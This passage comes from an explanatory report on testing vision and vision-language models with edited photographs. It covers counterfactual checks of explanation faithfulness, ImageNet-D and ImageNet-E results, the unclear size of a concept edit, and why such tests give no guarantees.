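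Other studies edit pictures to test a model's explanations. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) changed image features that five models had mentioned in their explanations. In a check with one model, switching the image editor had little effect on the score, while switching the language model that extracted the features and judged the answers had more. The researchers suggest that editors above a certain standard may be interchangeable, but they tried only two, and both could share the same faults.

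It is harder to draw conclusions from colour edits than from object removals. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* added a small colour-edit test to compare explanations given after an answer with reasoning written before it. In 15 of 16 comparisons, the results were too uncertain to establish a difference.

It is hard to tell how much these models have improved, because ImageNet-D tested CLIP and MiniGPT-4, an early vision-language model, while the studies from 2025 and 2026 use different models, pictures and questions. Some of the newer studies also measure explanations instead of accuracy. The older results are therefore not a reliable measure of current performance, but the newer ones don't show that the weakness is gone.

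### What do testers gain and lose by editing photographs?

Edited photographs are closer than generated images to the scenes a model will encounter. A real street contains shadows, signs and partly hidden objects that a bird generator never produces. An open vocabulary also lets testers find causes of failure that nobody listed, such as the teal vehicle.

Concept edits lack a well-defined budget. "Change the background" and "paint the vehicle teal" are both single instructions, but the first can alter most of the picture. The same instruction can also change one photograph slightly and another drastically. Two studies that each report the effect of "one edit" may therefore have tested changes of very different sizes.

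These tests also rarely search for the worst change. SeFaR concentrates on features that have already caused failures, so it can miss two features that are harmful only in combination. ImageNet-E includes such a search, which used one classifier's gradients to guide background edits. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost 29.92 points on these edits, compared with 13.35 on backgrounds that were merely more complex. The gradients came from a different network, so a search aimed at the ResNet itself might have caused an even larger drop.

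The tests also don't give guarantees. Strong winds caused no failures in the Mars test, but its edits came from only 100 photographs. Even if those were a random sample, at 95% confidence up to about 3% of similar photographs could fail within ten edits. A certificate would need a precise definition of the permitted changes, which an open vocabulary doesn't provide.

A tester could again limit the allowed edits by fixing a list of instructions. With 30 compatible instructions and at most two per picture, each photograph has 30 + 435 = 465 edited versions, which would cost about 59 yuan at the editing price in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*. Testing all 465 would find the worst result among them, but the editor could produce a different picture from the same instruction next time.
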